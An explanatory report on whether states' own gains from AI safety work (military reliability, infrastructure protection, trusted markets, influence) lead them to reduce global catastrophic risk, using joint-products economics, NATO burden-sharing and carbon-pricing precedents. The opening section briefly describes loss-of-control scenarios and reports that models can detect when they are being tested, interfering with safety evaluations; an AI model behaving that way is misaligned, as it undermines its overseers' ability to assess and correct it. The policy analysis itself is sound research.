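# What states gain from AI safety on their own account, and whether it leads them to reduce global risk

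## What AI safety means to a government, and who benefits from it

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. It includes research on how to build systems that behave as intended, tests before and after release, rules for the companies that make the systems, and plans for when something goes wrong. Governments began to treat it as a subject of diplomacy in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and India, and several states set up AI safety institutes to test models and help write standards.

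Who benefits from AI safety work depends largely on which kind of safety a government has in mind. The work can benefit the state's own soldiers, patients and companies, or everyone on Earth.

### Reliability, security and catastrophe

A reliable AI system consistently does what its user wants. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, lists everyday failures such as inventing precedents in legal briefs, giving wrong medical information, getting arithmetic wrong, and breaking down when conditions differ from those in training. Failures are riskier with AI agents, which take actions themselves instead of producing text for a person to read, because people have fewer chances to step in before a mistake does damage.

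Armed forces need more from an AI system than a low error rate. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on the use of AI by American military and intelligence agencies, distinguishes four qualities. Reliability means performing as required under given conditions, and robustness means continuing to do so in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards chosen objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor and correct the system. An agency that wants these qualities also needs assurance, meaning evidence from testing, evaluation and monitoring that a system will do what its user needs and that people can correct it.

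*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) distinguishes safety, which guards against accidents, from security, which guards against deliberate attacks. Governments use "security" both for protecting AI systems and for protecting the country from people who use AI as a weapon. The White House memorandum uses the first sense, defining AI security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, so that nobody can steal a model, tamper with it or put it out of action. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), addresses the second by telling American agencies to strengthen the cyber defence of federal networks and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools.

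"AI safety" has no settled definition. Bengio, Clare and colleagues define a safe system in their glossary as one that is unlikely to cause harm through malfunction or malicious misuse. Under that definition, stopping a criminal from extracting malware from a chatbot is a matter of safety, though the US government treats it as security.

Preventing catastrophe means reducing global catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on a worldwide scale, such as from an engineered pandemic or humans losing control of advanced AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues use "loss of control" only for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. For this to happen, AI systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how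 likely this is. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats loss of control as a separate policy area from the reliability of AI agents in the economy. It also reports that some behaviour relevant to loss of control already interferes with safety testing, for instance when a model can detect that it is being tested.

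The same technique can serve several of these purposes. A reliable way to interrupt an AI system is useful to a military officer, a bank and anyone worried about losing control of AI altogether. But achieving one purpose doesn't guarantee achieving another. A state could have a targeting system that hits exactly what its officers choose, and secure the software perfectly, without making anyone outside its borders safer. A frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) could answer customers' questions faultlessly and still explain to a terrorist how to grow a pathogen.

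### Private, public and impure public goods

Economists classify goods by whether people can be kept from using them and whether one person's use leaves less for others. A sandwich is a private good because its owner can keep it from other people, and once it is eaten there is none left. Street lighting is a public good because it lights the way for everyone who passes, including those who never paid for it, and one person's use leaves no less light for others. A flu vaccination is an impure public good, meaning that it has both a private and a public benefit. The vaccinated person is less likely to fall ill, and so less likely to infect others.

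Public goods invite free riding, which means contributing little or nothing because others' contributions benefit you anyway. A household that would pay for street lamps has a reason to wait and see whether its neighbours buy them first. Towns get round this by taxing everyone, but countries have no world government to tax them, as the research group AI Impacts (2016) pointed out. So the world gets too little of many global public goods, such as lower carbon emissions. These goods benefit every country, no country can be shut out of them, and one country's use leaves no less for the rest.

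Some AI safety research has this problem even inside one country. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research is probably undersupplied because whoever does it bears fixed, upfront costs, while the findings spill over to others. Rival companies can read published research for free, and so can rival countries.

People are less likely to free ride on vaccination than on street lighting, because vaccination gives them some protection that their neighbours' vaccinations cannot fully replace. Economists call goods with this mix of private and public benefit "joint products". This report asks what a state gains from AI safety on its own account because such gains may likewise make it less likely to free ride.

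A national private benefit is a gain from AI safety that goes only to the state that pays for it, whatever other states do. The gain is private relative to other countries, even if all the state's citizens share it. An army, for example, is a standard public good for the citizens it defends, because they all enjoy its protection, but that protection is private relative to other countries because it stops at the border.

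### Four benefits that a state can keep

The first benefit is military and intelligence reliability. Armed forces and spy agencies get systems that work when needed and stay under the command of the people responsible for them. The second is the protection of citizens and infrastructure, since a country that looks for weaknesses in its hospitals, banks and utilities can repair them before an attack. The third is trusted markets, in which people and firms buy AI products they would otherwise avoid. The fourth is influence abroad, which a state gains when other governments adopt its tests and standards or join the institutions it founds.

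Researchers and a government minister have directly described the market benefit of AI safety. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues say that worries about reliability and security are among the main obstacles to the adoption of AI agents. The *International AI Safety Report* is about risks from the most advanced AI, but the British minister Kanishka Narayan wrote in his foreword to it that shared understanding would build trust and enable adoption.

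Influence is harder to measure, though states visibly seek it. The OECD's *Strengthening global AI safety* describes a contest in which Singapore brought together experts from several Asian countries to test AI models against regional values and languages. It presents such work as a way to bring Southeast Asian views to global bodies. China has larger ambitions and wants to build an alternative institutional structure for AI governance, Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

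All four differ from a state's own share, the part of a global benefit that goes to its own citizens. Suppose a discovery lowers the risk of an engineered pandemic, and the reduction is worth $100 billion to humanity. A country that receives 2 percent of the benefit gains $2 billion, whether its own laboratory or one on another continent made the discovery. A gain is an own share if the state would still have it had somebody else done the work, and a national private benefit if it would not.

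An army's drones stop reliably on command because someone tested those drones, and a foreign army's tests on other machines are no substitute. The army's country would also share in a wider benefit, a world with fewer accidental clashes. Similarly, a hospital that secures its network protects its own patients, whereas patients everywhere benefit when nobody starts a pandemic.

For markets, a state's private gain is the extra business it gets when buyers trust the checks on products sold at home. Every country also benefits if safety work anywhere prevents a disaster that would have turned the public against AI worldwide. Influence is the most clearly private of the four because much of it is relative. When a government adopts Singapore's test methods, Beijing and Brussels have failed to win it over, even if they all gain something from a common method.

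Appeals for international cooperation usually rest on each state's own share of the benefits. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 agenda, includes the argument that no country benefits when AI incidents occur, because everyone would be harmed. This gives every state a reason to want safety but does not settle who will pay for it. A state can accept the argument and still expect others to pay.

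### How AI safety came to be called a global public good

The economist Scott Barrett argued in his book *Why Cooperate?* that global public goods come in several kinds, some much easier to supply than others. AI Impacts took up his classification in August 2016.

| Kind of good | Supply depends on | Example | Is an agreement hard to enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort by one country or group | Asteroid defence | Not normally |
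| Weakest link | The weakest individual effort | Eradicating a disease | Yes, unless countries need only coordinate |
| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all countries | Limiting climate change | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Non-use of nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time | No, though enough countries must join |

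AI Impacts applied these categories to "friendly AI", by which it meant a safe system far more capable than humans, used to benefit all humanity. The technical problem of controlling such a system resembled asteroid defence, because one country's solution could serve everyone and a country might find it worthwhile to pay for it alone. Stopping governments from keeping the benefits for themselves required mutual restraint, more like the non-use of nuclear weapons. The two problems were connected because mutual fear could start a race in which governments put speed ahead of safety. AI Impacts expected a substantial attempt at the technical problem only if there were no such race. Its analysis concerned a future in which governments led the development of AI, but companies led it then and still do, so the argument applies only in part.

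The phrase "global public good" came into wider use in discussions of AI safety in 2024. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, records that Chinese government and academic institutions released a report called *AI Safety as Global Public Goods* in Shanghai that July. The best-known version came two months later from the third meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together scientists from China and the West. Participants at the meeting, held in Venice, included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, compared the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began discussing nuclear weapons in 1957.

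IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) argues from the reach of the danger. Loss of human control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and the global nature of these risks "makes it necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good". The signatories made three proposals:

- States should conclude emergency preparedness agreements, under which national safety authorities would register models, share incident reports and agree in advance on warning signs and contingency plans.
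- Developers should have to present a "safety case", a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community, before deploying any model whose capabilities exceed a set threshold. Independent auditors would check it, and monitoring would continue after release.
- Governments, philanthropists and companies should pay for independent research into safety and into verification, so that one state could check another's claims. The statement asks for funds equal to a "significant fraction" of world spending on AI research and development; the version that Gardels printed sets the target at a third.

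The statement binds no government, but some of its signatories had close ties to governments. The *International Dialogues on AI Safety* list includes Kwok-Yan Lam, executive director of Singapore's AI Safety Institute. In the organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University says many governments, including China's, have drawn on the dialogues in making policy. Zhang was one of the conveners, and the account names no particular law or rule.

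### The question for states

The Venice signatories were concerned with catastrophe, and a government could accept their whole argument while spending its money on making its own drones reliable. Yet most of their proposals would start domestically, with national authorities that test models, collect incident reports and audit developers. They also asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation, distinct from strategic competition over AI. Less than two years later, the White House issued a memorandum ordering its agencies to prioritise research into reliable, robust, steerable and controllable AI. In the same memorandum, it promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. The signatories and the White House may well have called for some of the same research.

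National private benefits may lead states to help reduce global catastrophic risk, or only to make themselves safer. Which happens depends largely on jointness, which is how much global protection each unit of domestic safety work also produces. Domestic safety work is whatever protects a state's own systems, citizens and markets. Jointness is high when one country repairs a flaw in software used worldwide and publishes the repair. It is zero when the benefit stays inside a single weapon system. It can also be negative, because strong defences in one country may displace attackers or risky activity to a neighbour with weaker defences.

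## How a national benefit changes what a state contributes

In *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, Cornes and Sandler (1984) developed a model of joint products for individual consumers and applied it to military alliances, fisheries and savings. If the consumer is a state, the model can show how a national private benefit changes how much safety work its government chooses to do.

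### The joint products model

Suppose a state can buy safety work, such as tests of AI systems, at price p per unit. Each unit yields β (beta) units of a private benefit, which only the buyer enjoys, and γ (gamma) units of a public benefit, which every state enjoys. For example, a test might make the buyer's drones more reliable and reveal a flaw that developers everywhere can fix. Cornes and Sandler treat β and γ as fixed, so the buyer can't get one benefit without the other.

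The state has a limited budget, and whatever it doesn't spend on safety goes on other things. It expects other states to produce a certain amount of the public benefit, and takes that amount as given. It then keeps buying until one more unit is worth exactly what it costs:

p = (β × value of the private benefit) + (γ × value of the public benefit)

The value of each benefit is what the state would pay for one more unit of it. Suppose a test costs $10 million and yields two units of private benefit, worth $3 million each to the state, and one unit of public benefit, worth $4 million to the state. The test is then worth $10 million to the state, just enough for the state to buy it. Without the private benefit, it would be worth only $4 million, and the state would turn it down.

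The $4 million is the state's own share of the public benefit. If nine other states gained $4 million each, the test would be worth $46 million to all ten together, but the buyer has no reason to count the $36 million that goes to the others. So states buy too little safety work even when they also benefit from it privately. Cornes and Sandler call this "easy riding", because "free riding" suggests contributing nothing, and most beneficiaries of a public good contribute something.

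### Why a state may do more when others do more

In the standard model of a public good, β is zero, and other states' work can fully replace a state's own. When others do more, the state values further protection less and cuts back. But the free protection also makes the state richer in effect, and it may spend some of the gain on more protection. Without this income effect, the state cuts one unit for every unit that others add, and the total stays the same however many countries there are.

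A private benefit weakens this response, because a state that cuts back loses something that other states' work can't replace. The response can reverse if the two benefits are complements, meaning that the private benefit becomes more valuable as the public one grows. Suppose one more unit of protection from abroad raises the value of the private benefit by a and lowers the value of further public benefit by b. Income effects aside, the state does more safety work when β × a is greater than γ × b.

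In trusted markets, other countries' efforts to prevent an AI disaster could give a state more reason to pay for its own safety testing. A national safety certificate for AI products is worth little if a disaster elsewhere has put buyers off AI altogether, so those efforts make the certificate more valuable. In network defence, other countries' efforts could lead a state to contribute less. If foreign police break up a gang that attacks hospitals, a country's own defences have fewer attacks to stop, and its government may spend less on them.

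When a good is purely public, only the income effect can lead a contributor to give more because others give more. Cornes and Sandler (1994), in *The Comparative Static Properties of the Impure Public Good Model*, confirmed that this response can occur without the income effect when the good has both private and public benefits. Murdoch and Sandler tested the idea on the military spending of NATO members.

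### Standard claims about free riding that fail

Cornes and Sandler began their 1984 paper with five claims that economists generally accepted about public goods, and argued that none of them is always true.

The best-known claim about free riding is that it gets worse as a group grows. But when the private and public benefits are complements, each member may contribute more as others join, and the group may come closer to contributing the ideal amount. Cornes and Sandler show that a larger group can make the problem better or worse, and they don't predict which will happen in any given case.

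Two identical countries can end up contributing very different amounts, though economists had also assumed that identical contributors would contribute equally. If one country expects little from the other, it does most of the work itself, and the other, seeing this, does little. Neither then has any reason to change. This can happen with a pure public good too, so unequal contributions don't prove that the countries differ in wealth or in how much they care about safety.

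Cornes and Sandler found an exception to a third claim, that contributors who act independently always produce too little of a public good. The exception occurs when people eventually have as much of the good as they could want. It matters little for catastrophic risk, because no government is likely to reach the point where reducing the risk further is worth nothing to it.

The fourth claim was about stability, or whether contributions return to their old level after a small disturbance. Economists thought stability depended only on the income effect, but with joint products it also depends on whether the benefits are complements or substitutes. If each country responds too strongly to the others, contributions can keep rising instead of settling.

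Cornes and Sandler proposed an index to measure the extent of free riding, which economists had thought nobody could measure. The index divides the amount each contributor provides by the amount that would be best for everyone. A score of 1 means no free riding, and a score near 0 means a lot of it.

### Ten identical countries

Another example with invented numbers shows how much a national benefit can do. Ten identical countries each choose an amount of safety effort, q, at a cost of ½q², so each further unit costs more than the last. A unit of effort is worth β to the country that makes it, and γ = 1 to every country, including that one. Each country's net gain is therefore:

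βq + γ × (total effort of all ten) − ½q²

One more unit of effort costs a country about q. A country acting on its own account stops where this cost equals its own gain, at q = β + γ. The best amount for all ten countries together is q = β + 10γ, which includes the gain to every country.

With no national benefit (β = 0), each country makes 1 unit of effort when 10 would be best. With a national benefit of β = 5, each makes 6 units when 15 would be best. Total effort rises from 10 to 60 units, which makes every country much better off. Free riding also falls by Cornes and Sandler's index, which rises from 0.1 to 0.4.

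But the shortfall is 9 units per country in both cases, because each country still ignores the benefit to the other nine. The loss from failing to cooperate is also the same, at 40.5 per country. With β = 0, each country gains 9.5 when it could have gained 50, and with β = 5 it gains 72 when it could have gained 112.5.

In this example no country responds to what the others do, because the value of a unit of effort never changes. Countries would respond if their efforts were complementary. If every 10 units of effort abroad raised β by 0.5, a country making 6 units would make 6.5 after the others added 10.

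### National benefits and international agreements

Countries might close the gap by signing an agreement, and one might expect national benefits to make them more willing to join. Finus and Rübbelke (2008) examined this for climate treaties in *Coalition Formation and the Ancillary Benefits of Climate Policy*. Cutting greenhouse gases also brings local benefits such as cleaner air. One of their models has the same form as the ten-country example. Signatories choose the effort that is best for them as a group, and every other country acts alone. An agreement is stable if no signatory would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

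The stable agreement in this model has three members, with or without national benefits. In the ten-country example with β = 5, the three signatories would each make 8 units of effort and the other seven countries would each make 6. The total would be 66, compared with 60 without an agreement and 150 in the best case. A fourth country would gain 78 by staying out and only 76.5 by joining. It gets its national benefit whether or not it signs, so the benefit gives it no extra reason to sign.

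In another of their models, a national benefit can reduce the number of countries in the agreement. Each country either acts or doesn't. Suppose that acting costs a country 1 and brings every country 0.2. No country would act alone, but five can agree to act together because each then breaks even. If acting also gives the country that acts a national benefit of 0.4, three countries are enough to break even and any others do better by staying out, so three countries act instead of five.

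Finus and Rübbelke assumed that countries are identical, and said that future models should allow for differences. Real treaties also have side payments, penalties and later rounds of negotiation. Still, their results make it unsafe to assume that a government with strong reasons of its own to work on safety will also be keener on a treaty.

### Domestic work, global work and jointness

In the ten-country example, every unit of effort protects the whole world, but much domestic safety work does not. A more realistic version lets each country choose separately how much domestic work (d) and how much global work (g) to do. Each kind of work lowers the country's payoff by half the square of its amount. A unit of domestic work is worth β to the country itself and also gives the world φ (phi) units of protection, where φ is called the jointness. A unit of global work gives the world one unit of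 protection.

Each country then chooses d = β + φγ, because it counts its national benefit plus its own share of the global protection that domestic work happens to produce. It chooses g = γ, as before. Its contribution to global protection is g + φd, which comes to:

γ + φβ + φ²γ

With β = 5 and γ = 1, the results depend heavily on φ.

| Jointness (φ) | Domestic work per country | Global work per country | Contribution to global protection | Contribution that would be best for all ten |
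|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 4.8 | 1 | 0.04 | 9.4 |
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 3.75 | 15 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 25 |

The amount of domestic work hardly varies between rows, so a country's safety budget would look much the same in each, but its contribution to global protection ranges from almost nothing to 7. When jointness (φ) is −0.2, the harm from domestic work cancels nearly all the good from global work. If jointness falls below about −0.21, each country leaves the world less protected than if it had done no safety work.

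Raising the national benefit (β) increases a country's contribution only if jointness (φ) is positive, because each extra unit of β adds φ units to the contribution. If β doubles from 5 to 10, the contribution rises from 7 to 12 when φ = 1, stays at 1 when φ = 0, and falls from 0.04 to −0.96 when φ = −0.2.

Countries still contribute too little when jointness is high. Each country contributes 7 times as much at φ = 1 as at φ = 0, but the shortfall grows from 9 to 18 because countries then do too little domestic work as well as too little global work.

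These figures also assume that domestic work takes nothing away from global work. In practice, both may need the same engineers and budget. Suppose the cost is half the square of the total work, so that a country does only the kind of work it values more. With β = 5 and φ = 0, it does 5 units of domestic work and contributes nothing to the world. Without the national benefit, it would have contributed 1 unit. The national benefit raises its contribution only if jointness is above about 0.19.

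Kotchen (2006), in *Green Markets and Private Provision of Public Goods*, found a similar danger with environmentally friendly products. A shopper who buys shade-grown coffee gets a drink and helps preserve bird habitat, but may then give less to a conservation charity. Kotchen showed that, under reasonable conditions, a market in such products can either improve or harm the environment.

Some features of AI safety research should make jointness high. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that intangible assets such as algorithms spill over to other users more often than other assets do. A state that pays for a new way to detect deception in its own models may therefore help everyone who builds models. But the purpose of the work limits what spills over. The paper predicts that insurers would not fund speculative techniques with no bearing on their policyholders' existing products.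 A defence ministry that wants its current drones to work may be just as selective.

Jointness can also be low because a state has good reasons to keep its findings secret. Blomquist and colleagues describe safety and capability as entangled, because some safety measures make AI systems more capable or need advanced systems to work. Publishing such a measure could also spread abilities with military uses. A government might keep it secret, which would bring φ close to zero, or publish it and risk making φ negative.

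### When the best or the weakest effort decides

All these results assume that global protection is the sum of every country's contribution. They change in the weakest-link and best-effort cases of Barrett's classification, which Hirshleifer (1983) had already distinguished in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. If one country's careless lab could start a pandemic, the weakest effort may determine how safe everyone is. In the ten-country example, countries without a national benefit could then settle at any common level of effort between 0 and 1, because no country gains by doing more than the least careful one. A national benefit of 5 raises this range to between 5 and 6. Since 6 is also the best level for all, the shortfall can vanish. But every country must have the benefit, because a country without it would make at most 1 unit of effort and limit global protection to that level. AI Impacts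 expected the best effort to determine the outcome for the technical problem of controlling very advanced AI. In that case, a national benefit of 5 raises the best effort from 1 to 6, when 15 would be ideal. The other nine countries each make 5 units of effort, which add nothing to global protection. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) predicted that free riding would be least when the weakest effort determines the outcome and greatest when the best one does, and its experiments strongly supported this.

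### What the model leaves out

In the joint products model, a state is a single buyer with clear preferences. Real governments divide the work among ministries and agencies, and one may pay for work that benefits another. A defence ministry has reason to fund tests of its own weapons, but little reason to spend its budget on publishing the results for foreign hospitals. Even a large national benefit could therefore lead to no action if no single agency gains enough to ask for the money.

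Companies build most AI systems and have their own incentives. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supplier of language models that sells to several competing firms. Competition generally led those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the supplier could invest too little because it was not paid the full value of its safety work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that a developer who delays a release to test more may lose customers to a less cautious rival. A government that wants a national benefit may therefore have to pay companies for the safety work or require it by law.

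Uncertainty probably leads governments to favour domestic work. An army can count how often its drones fail before and after a round of testing, but nobody can observe a fall in the probability of a global catastrophe in the same way. Officials who must justify their spending may therefore give full weight to β and very little to γ. They may overlook some national benefits too. In *Public good provision and ancillary benefits*, the published version of their climate study, Finus and Rübbelke (2013) are careful to say what such benefits would do "if" governments noticed them.

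A more serious omission in Cornes and Sandler is rivalry. They assume that a buyer's private benefit leaves nobody worse off. But when a state tests a weapon to make it more reliable, the country it is aimed at can be worse off, even if the testing also adds a little global protection. That country may respond by building faster and testing less. Blomquist and colleagues note that a great power may find it worthwhile to supply some safety alone, but warn that great powers acting independently may still speed up a race and undo part of the benefit.

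*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the development of artificial general intelligence as a race between two identical players who face a common danger. It also sketches an extension in which the players choose how much to spend on safety research. If they spend different amounts, they face different risks that their own systems will be misaligned. A state that had done more safety work might then hurry because it believed the world would be better off if it won.

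Cornes and Sandler also assume that each buyer takes the others' behaviour as given. They concede that this is hard to defend as a literal description of two people, and easier to accept for a large group. Frontier AI is closer to the small-group case, since companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models. Each of the two governments knows that the other is watching and may respond. This could make matters worse, as in a race, but it could also help. Cornes and Sandler describe "Kantian" behaviour, in which each party assumes that the others will do as it does. Identical parties who reasoned this way would choose the best amount for everyone, and Cornes and Sandler suggest that small groups may be more likely to reason this way.

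## NATO and carbon pricing: two precedents with measured national benefits

Military alliances and climate policy both combine national benefits with shared ones, and economists have decades of figures on each. NATO members' defence budgets show how contributions changed as the national benefits of defence spending grew. Economists have also estimated the national benefit of carbon pricing in dollars for each large emitter, so we can see how much of that benefit governments act on.

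### Large allies and small ones

In the summer of 1965 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the military, asked the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser for an argument that would persuade America's allies to pay more for defence. The United States was spending 9 percent of its gross national product on defence, far more than its allies. Zeckhauser (2015), in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, recalls that their answer disappointed their superiors, because they concluded that the United States was getting as much help as it should expect.

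Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, treated NATO's defence as a pure public good, because forces that deter an attack on one member also deter attacks on the others at little extra cost. They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, identical except that Big Atlantis has twice the people and twice the income. An extra unit of defence is worth twice as much to Big Atlantis because it protects twice as much there. If Big Atlantis starts out paying exactly twice what Little Atlantis pays, either Big Atlantis will want more defence or Little Atlantis will want less, and the burden will shift towards the larger ally. Without income effects, Little Atlantis ends up spending nothing.

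Larger members should therefore spend a larger fraction of their income on defence. To test this, Olson and Zeckhauser ranked 14 NATO members by gross national product in 1964 and by the percentage of it they spent on defence. The correlation between the rankings was 0.49, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. A correlation that high would arise by chance less than one time in twenty. The United States came first in both rankings, and Luxembourg, which spent 1.7 percent, came last in both.

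Portugal fitted the pattern worst. It had the second-smallest economy but the second-highest burden, at 7.7 percent, because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. That war had nothing to do with NATO, though the extra troops may have strengthened the alliance. Without Portugal, the correlation in the same figures rises to about 0.73.

Olson and Zeckhauser recognised that such national benefits would make the burden less uneven and bring total spending closer to the ideal. They therefore concluded, paradoxically, that an alliance can lose some of its unity without becoming weaker, because allies that distrust each other may keep larger armies in case they ever fight each other. Worse coordination would waste part of the extra strength.

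### Why the prediction stopped fitting

After the mid-1960s, the link between an ally's size and its burden largely disappeared. In *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of NATO*, Murdoch and Sandler (1982) explained allies' behaviour with a refined version of the joint products model, in which each ally's defence budget yields national benefits as well as shared ones. Their generalised least squares regressions of 12 allies' defence spending were consistent with their prediction that an ally's response to the others' spending depends on its income and on whether the national and shared benefits are complements or substitutes. In a later study of ten allies, which Finus and Rübbelke summarise, Murdoch and Sandler found that a model with national benefits fitted military spending better than one without.

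*On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond* (Sandler and Murdoch, 2000) attributes the change to a shift in NATO's strategy. Until 1966 the alliance relied on the threat of American nuclear retaliation, which could protect 15 allies as easily as one. In 1967 it adopted "flexible response", which meant answering an attack with measured force and escalating only if necessary. This required conventional forces, and troops guarding one stretch of border could not also guard another. An ally that neglected its own army could attract an attack, so even small allies had reason to pay for their own defense.

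| Period | NATO strategy | Did larger allies spend a larger share of income? |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–66 | Nuclear retaliation | Yes |
| 1967–80 | Flexible response | No significant link, except in 1973 |
| 1981–90 | Flexible response, with a nuclear build-up | Slightly stronger link, still not significant |
| 1991–99 | Crisis management and peacekeeping | No significant link |

Sandler and Murdoch also compared what each ally paid with what it had to protect. They measured an ally's benefit by averaging its shares of NATO's total income, population and exposed borders. In 1990 the Netherlands paid 1.47 percent of NATO's defence spending and received 1.54 percent of the benefits by this measure, while France paid 8.45 percent and received 6.39 percent. A statistical test found no significant difference between the two sets of shares in any year of the 1990s. Earlier studies had found a mismatch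 in 1960, when NATO relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation, and in 1985, during the Reagan administration's arms build-up.

These tests are fairly weak. With only 15 countries, a test can easily miss a real difference, and the equal weights on income, population and borders were an admitted guess. Larger allies also cut their budgets faster after the Cold War, which would have evened out the burden regardless of what each ally gained from its own forces. But the timing supports the explanation, since the link between size and burden disappeared when NATO's strategy began to depend on conventional troops.

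A fairer division of spending did not necessarily mean more protection for the alliance. Britain kept forces in the Falkland Islands, 12,000 kilometres away, and Greece and Turkey built up their forces because of their dispute over Cyprus. This all counted as NATO members' defence spending, but Sandler and Murdoch say the benefits went largely to the countries that paid. The Greek and Turkish build-ups helped make the smaller allies look less like free riders, but because the two countries were arming against each other, the benefit to other members was probably negative.

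Sandler and Murdoch expected the old imbalance to return because NATO was taking on peacekeeping and efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which benefit countries whether or not they contribute. The correlation between members' size and burden rose slightly between 1997 and 1999, but not enough to confirm the forecast.

A small state has to test the AI systems that its own hospitals and soldiers use, whatever the United States or China does, just as a small NATO ally needed troops on its own border. It has far less reason to fund research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, because it can read the results for free. If NATO is a guide, the largest AI powers will pay for most of that research, but even they will fund less than would be best for everyone.

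The NATO comparison fails where it depends on a common enemy. A stronger Portuguese army was at worst useless to Belgium, but a more reliable Chinese weapon could make the United States less safe. When NATO allies mistrusted each other, the extra forces they built could still fight on the same side, whereas mistrust between AI rivals brings no such shared benefit.

### What carbon pricing is worth to the country that does it

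Burning less coal slows climate change for everyone and cleans the air nearby. In an International Monetary Fund working paper, *How Much Carbon Pricing is in Countries' Own Interests?*, Parry, Veung and Heine (2014) calculated the price each of the 20 largest emitters should have put on carbon dioxide in 2010 if it ignored the benefits to the climate.

Parry and colleagues began with the domestic harm each fuel does per ton of carbon dioxide released. For coal and natural gas, this is mainly deaths from air pollution. Petrol and diesel also cause traffic jams and accidents, and lorries damage roads. The researchers then subtracted any fuel tax that already discouraged the harm, or added any subsidy that encouraged it. A country's best carbon price is the average of the results, weighted by how much each fuel would contribute to the fall in emissions.

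To calculate the health figures for coal plants, the researchers estimated how much of the pollution people inhale, how many deaths it causes, and how much people would pay to reduce the risk. They valued a premature death at $3.7 million in the average OECD country and at less in poorer ones.

The average price was $57.5 per ton. If each country had charged its own best price, emissions would have been 13.5 percent lower in the 20 countries and 10.8 percent lower worldwide. A US government study had estimated the worldwide climate damage from a ton of carbon dioxide at $35. By these estimates, a country gained more on average from avoiding a ton of its own emissions than the whole world gained from the reduced climate damage.

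National benefits varied widely. China's best price was $63 per ton, almost entirely because its coal plants were dirty and many people lived near them. The best price was $36 for the United States and $11.5 for Australia. Saudi Arabia burned no coal, but its best price was $291, just over half of which reflected its fuel subsidies. Brazil's was minus $23, because it used little coal and already taxed motor fuel more than the domestic harm justified.

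Parry and colleagues found that a uniform price of $52 would cut the 20 countries' total emissions by as much as letting each country choose its own price. But Australia, Brazil, Italy and South Africa would lose from the uniform price unless they counted the climate benefit, and the total national benefit was 23 percent higher when each country chose its own.

All these figures are rough. The average price falls to $29.3 if the estimates of domestic harm are halved and rises to $85.7 if they are raised by half. The predicted cut in emissions ranges from 7.1 to 19.3 percent, depending on how strongly people respond to fuel prices. Some of the benefit also goes to neighbouring countries, because pollution from tall smokestacks crosses borders. The gain roughly doubles if governments use the revenue to cut other taxes, but the costs exceed the national benefits if they use it poorly.

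Actual prices were far lower. None of the 20 countries had a meaningful tax on coal or natural gas in 2010, and permits in the European Union's emissions trading system had cost less than $10 per ton since January 2013. The average carbon price has since risen to nearly $21 per ton, about twice its level ten years earlier, according to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026). The world's 87 carbon pricing policies cover just over 29 percent of greenhouse gas emissions. If the average covers only those emissions, the price across all emissions is about $6. The gap between these prices and the $57.5 is even wider after adjusting for inflation, because the $57.5 is in 2010 dollars.

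Progress has also been uneven. H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen* reports that carbon prices average $68 in Europe and Central Asia, which bring in more than 85 percent of the world's carbon pricing revenue. Canada abolished its federal fuel charge in April 2025. India, Japan and Vietnam are among the countries with new schemes, according to Zawya's *Global carbon emissions pricing raised record $107bln in 2025*.

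One reason for the shortfall is that governments often overlook national benefits, as *Minimum participation requirements and the role of co-benefits in international climate policy* (Brumme and Rübbelke, 2023) notes from a review of the research. Another is that a country can clean its air by fitting pollution controls to its power plants instead of burning less coal. China's price of $63 assumes that every coal plant is as clean as those that already have controls. At the average pollution level of all its plants, the price would be $122. Fitting the controls everywhere would therefore remove about half of China's own reason to cut carbon emissions, without helping the climate.

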